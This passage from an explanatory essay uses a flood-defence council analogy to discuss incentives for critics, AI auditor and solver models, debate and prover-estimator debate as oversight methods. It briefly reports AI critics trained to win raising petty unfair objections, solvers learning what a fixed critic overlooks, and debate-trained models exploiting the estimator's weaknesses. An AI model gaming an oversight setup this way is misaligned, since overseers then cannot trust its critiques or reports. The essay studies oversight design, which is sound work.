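| 30% | 40% | 23.3 | 15 (impossible) |

Even when $e$ is below $d$, there may be no suitable penalty, because finding a real fault takes work and inventing one doesn't. If studying the pumps lowers the wall proposer's payoff by 3, the upper limit in the third row falls from 30 to 18, below the penalty the council needs to stop false criticism.

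Most critics will also be unsure whether they are right. With the figures in the first row and a penalty of 5, a critic will report a flaw only if it thinks the flaw has at least a 19% chance of being real. A penalty of 20 raises that threshold to 67%. A council that wants to hear about any flaw with at least a 25% chance of being real should set the penalty at 6.

Academic peer review has a similar problem, since careless reviewers can get good papers rejected. *Position* (2026) proposes a credit system in which a reviewer could lose points after a complaint from a paper's authors. To limit wrongful penalties, it requires near-unanimous agreement from the other reviewers and confirmation by the senior reviewer in charge, allows appeals and keeps deductions small. It argues that the remaining wrongful penalties are acceptable because losing a few points does little lasting harm.

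These safeguards involve a trade-off. Suppose three engineers judge each disputed criticism independently, each with the accuracy in the first row, and the council punishes the critic only if all three call the criticism false. The chance of punishing a true criticism falls from 10% to 0.1%, but the chance of catching a false one also falls, from 80% to 51%. The penalty then has to exceed 9.5 instead of 2.5, so it can't be very small. The council might also penalise proposers for failed complaints, since a target has an incentive to call true criticism false, as campaigns did in Ohio.

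Penalties can even discourage critics from looking for flaws. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an AI system that solves problems and another that audits the answers. The auditor earns a reward for catching a wrong answer, but it pays a cost for each audit and a penalty for flagging a correct one. Say the reward is 10, the audit costs 1 and the penalty is $F$. If 80% of plans are sound and the auditor has no idea which, its average gain from an audit is

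$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8F - 1 = 1 - 0.8F$$

An auditor gains from inspecting plans only if $F$ is below 1.25. If 95% of plans are sound, the auditor loses even without a penalty. Rules that make proposers more careful therefore remove the auditor's reason to inspect their work, and the proposers can then become careless again.

Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting the rewards during training. On programming tasks, this reduced wrong answers that the solver presented as correct by up to 52%. That figure measures only the solver's errors, so it doesn't show whether penalties make the auditor less likely to flag good code.

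### A critic with nothing to gain

An AI that is rewarded for beating its rivals still has a reason to criticise them unfairly, even when it is told to be fair. Kenton and colleagues trained critics to win, and those critics raised the same petty objections whether they were told to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution.

The critics that Elasky and colleagues used had no answer of their own to promote. Most of their mistakes came from approving bad answers, not inventing faults. In a discussion attached to *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers accepted a commenter's point that this form of debate isn't adversarial. Their results are therefore better evidence for independent critics than for rival ones.

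The council may also lose little by not rewarding its critic for winning. Kenton and colleagues report that *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic to win arguments added little.

An independent critic seems less suitable for training proposers than for judging a single set of plans. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, using an outside critic that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic, possibly because the solver learns what a fixed critic overlooks.

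An accurate critic also has to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues first used an answer key to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it learned only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

A council has no complete list of the faults in a real flood plan, so it can't fully check a critic's work, and a critic that gets a fixed reward has little reason to read the plan closely. The council could plant faults in copies of the plans and reward the critic for finding them, with deductions for objections to sections that engineers have already approved. This is only a suggestion, and it would work best for the kinds of fault that the council already knows how to plant.

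### Prover-estimator debate

The rules so far assume that a critic can identify the flaw in a rival's case, but sometimes it can't. Suppose the pump proposer divides its case into ten claims. Both proposers can tell from past projects that one claim is false, but not which one. If the wall proposer has to name the false claim, it will probably name a true one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

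*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format in which the critic gives probabilities instead of attacking. The prover (here the pump proposer) breaks its case into claims, and the estimator (the wall proposer) states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They break that claim down in the same way, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

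If the prover says that the final estimate is too low, it gains, and the estimator loses,

$$\text{outcome} - \text{estimate}$$

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Say the ten claims are already simple enough to judge, and the estimator puts each at 90%. The prover picks one and says the estimate is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average it gains nothing, so it can't profit from a flaw that neither side can find. If the estimator had unfairly put each claim at 40%, the prover would have gained 0.5 on average. The cost of unfair criticism therefore grows with its unfairness, and an accurate estimate costs nothing on average.

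However, the format can reject a sound plan that depends on many uncertain parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this fragility as $\rho$. If each claim has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion that most studies support it has a $\rho$ of 4. A flood plan that fails if any one of twenty parts fails has a $\rho$ of 20. A higher $\rho$ reduces the margin by which an honest prover is sure to win. The format can't distinguish an argument that is too fragile from a false one, so it rejects a plan if every available argument for the plan is too fragile.

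These are mathematical results, not experiments. The original definition of fragility caused an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected. In the proof, the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a step.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to use this format on questions about long passages, with larger models as the final checkers. They report that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. They blame the training method and not just the size of the models. But they used a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability even before training. The experiment shows that training can fail to find a good strategy even when one exists, but it is weak evidence of how larger models would do.

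### Two criticisms of the pump plan

Suppose one of the council's published measures is whether a plan keeps working through the worst flood it has to withstand, even if the mains power fails. The wall proposer wants to submit two criticisms of the pump plan:

- **Admissible:** "Drawing 14 puts the pumps' only substation 2.1 metres above normal river level. The council's flood study expects the water to reach 2.6 metres. The plan lists no backup generators."
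- **Inadmissible:** "The pump plan is a gamble, and schemes like it have failed all over the country."

An engineer can check the first criticism with one drawing, one page of the flood study and the list of equipment. The second might be true, but nobody can test "a gamble", and "schemes like it" doesn't identify any schemes. The wall proposer could make it admissible by naming schemes that failed and showing that they used the same design as the rival plan.

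The pump proposer then replies, perhaps by pointing to generators in an annex. If they are there, the wall proposer incurs the penalty. The council doesn't have to decide whether the wall proposer lied or overlooked the annex, as an American court would if a politician sued over a false attack. The same measure applies to the wall, so if its floodgates need electricity to close, the pump proposer can say so. Neither proposer has much reason to question the rainfall forecast that all three plans use, so the council should ask the independent critic to check it.

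These rules don't handle every important criticism. The wall proposer may believe that families on the lowest streets will refuse to sell their homes, which would ruin the wetland plan. No document can show whether they will, and the families won't decide until after the council has voted, so neither a penalty nor a prover-estimator debate could be settled in time. Banning the criticism would hide a serious risk, but allowing it would invite similar predictions about every plan. The council could instead let the proposer raise it as a question, then survey the families before the vote.
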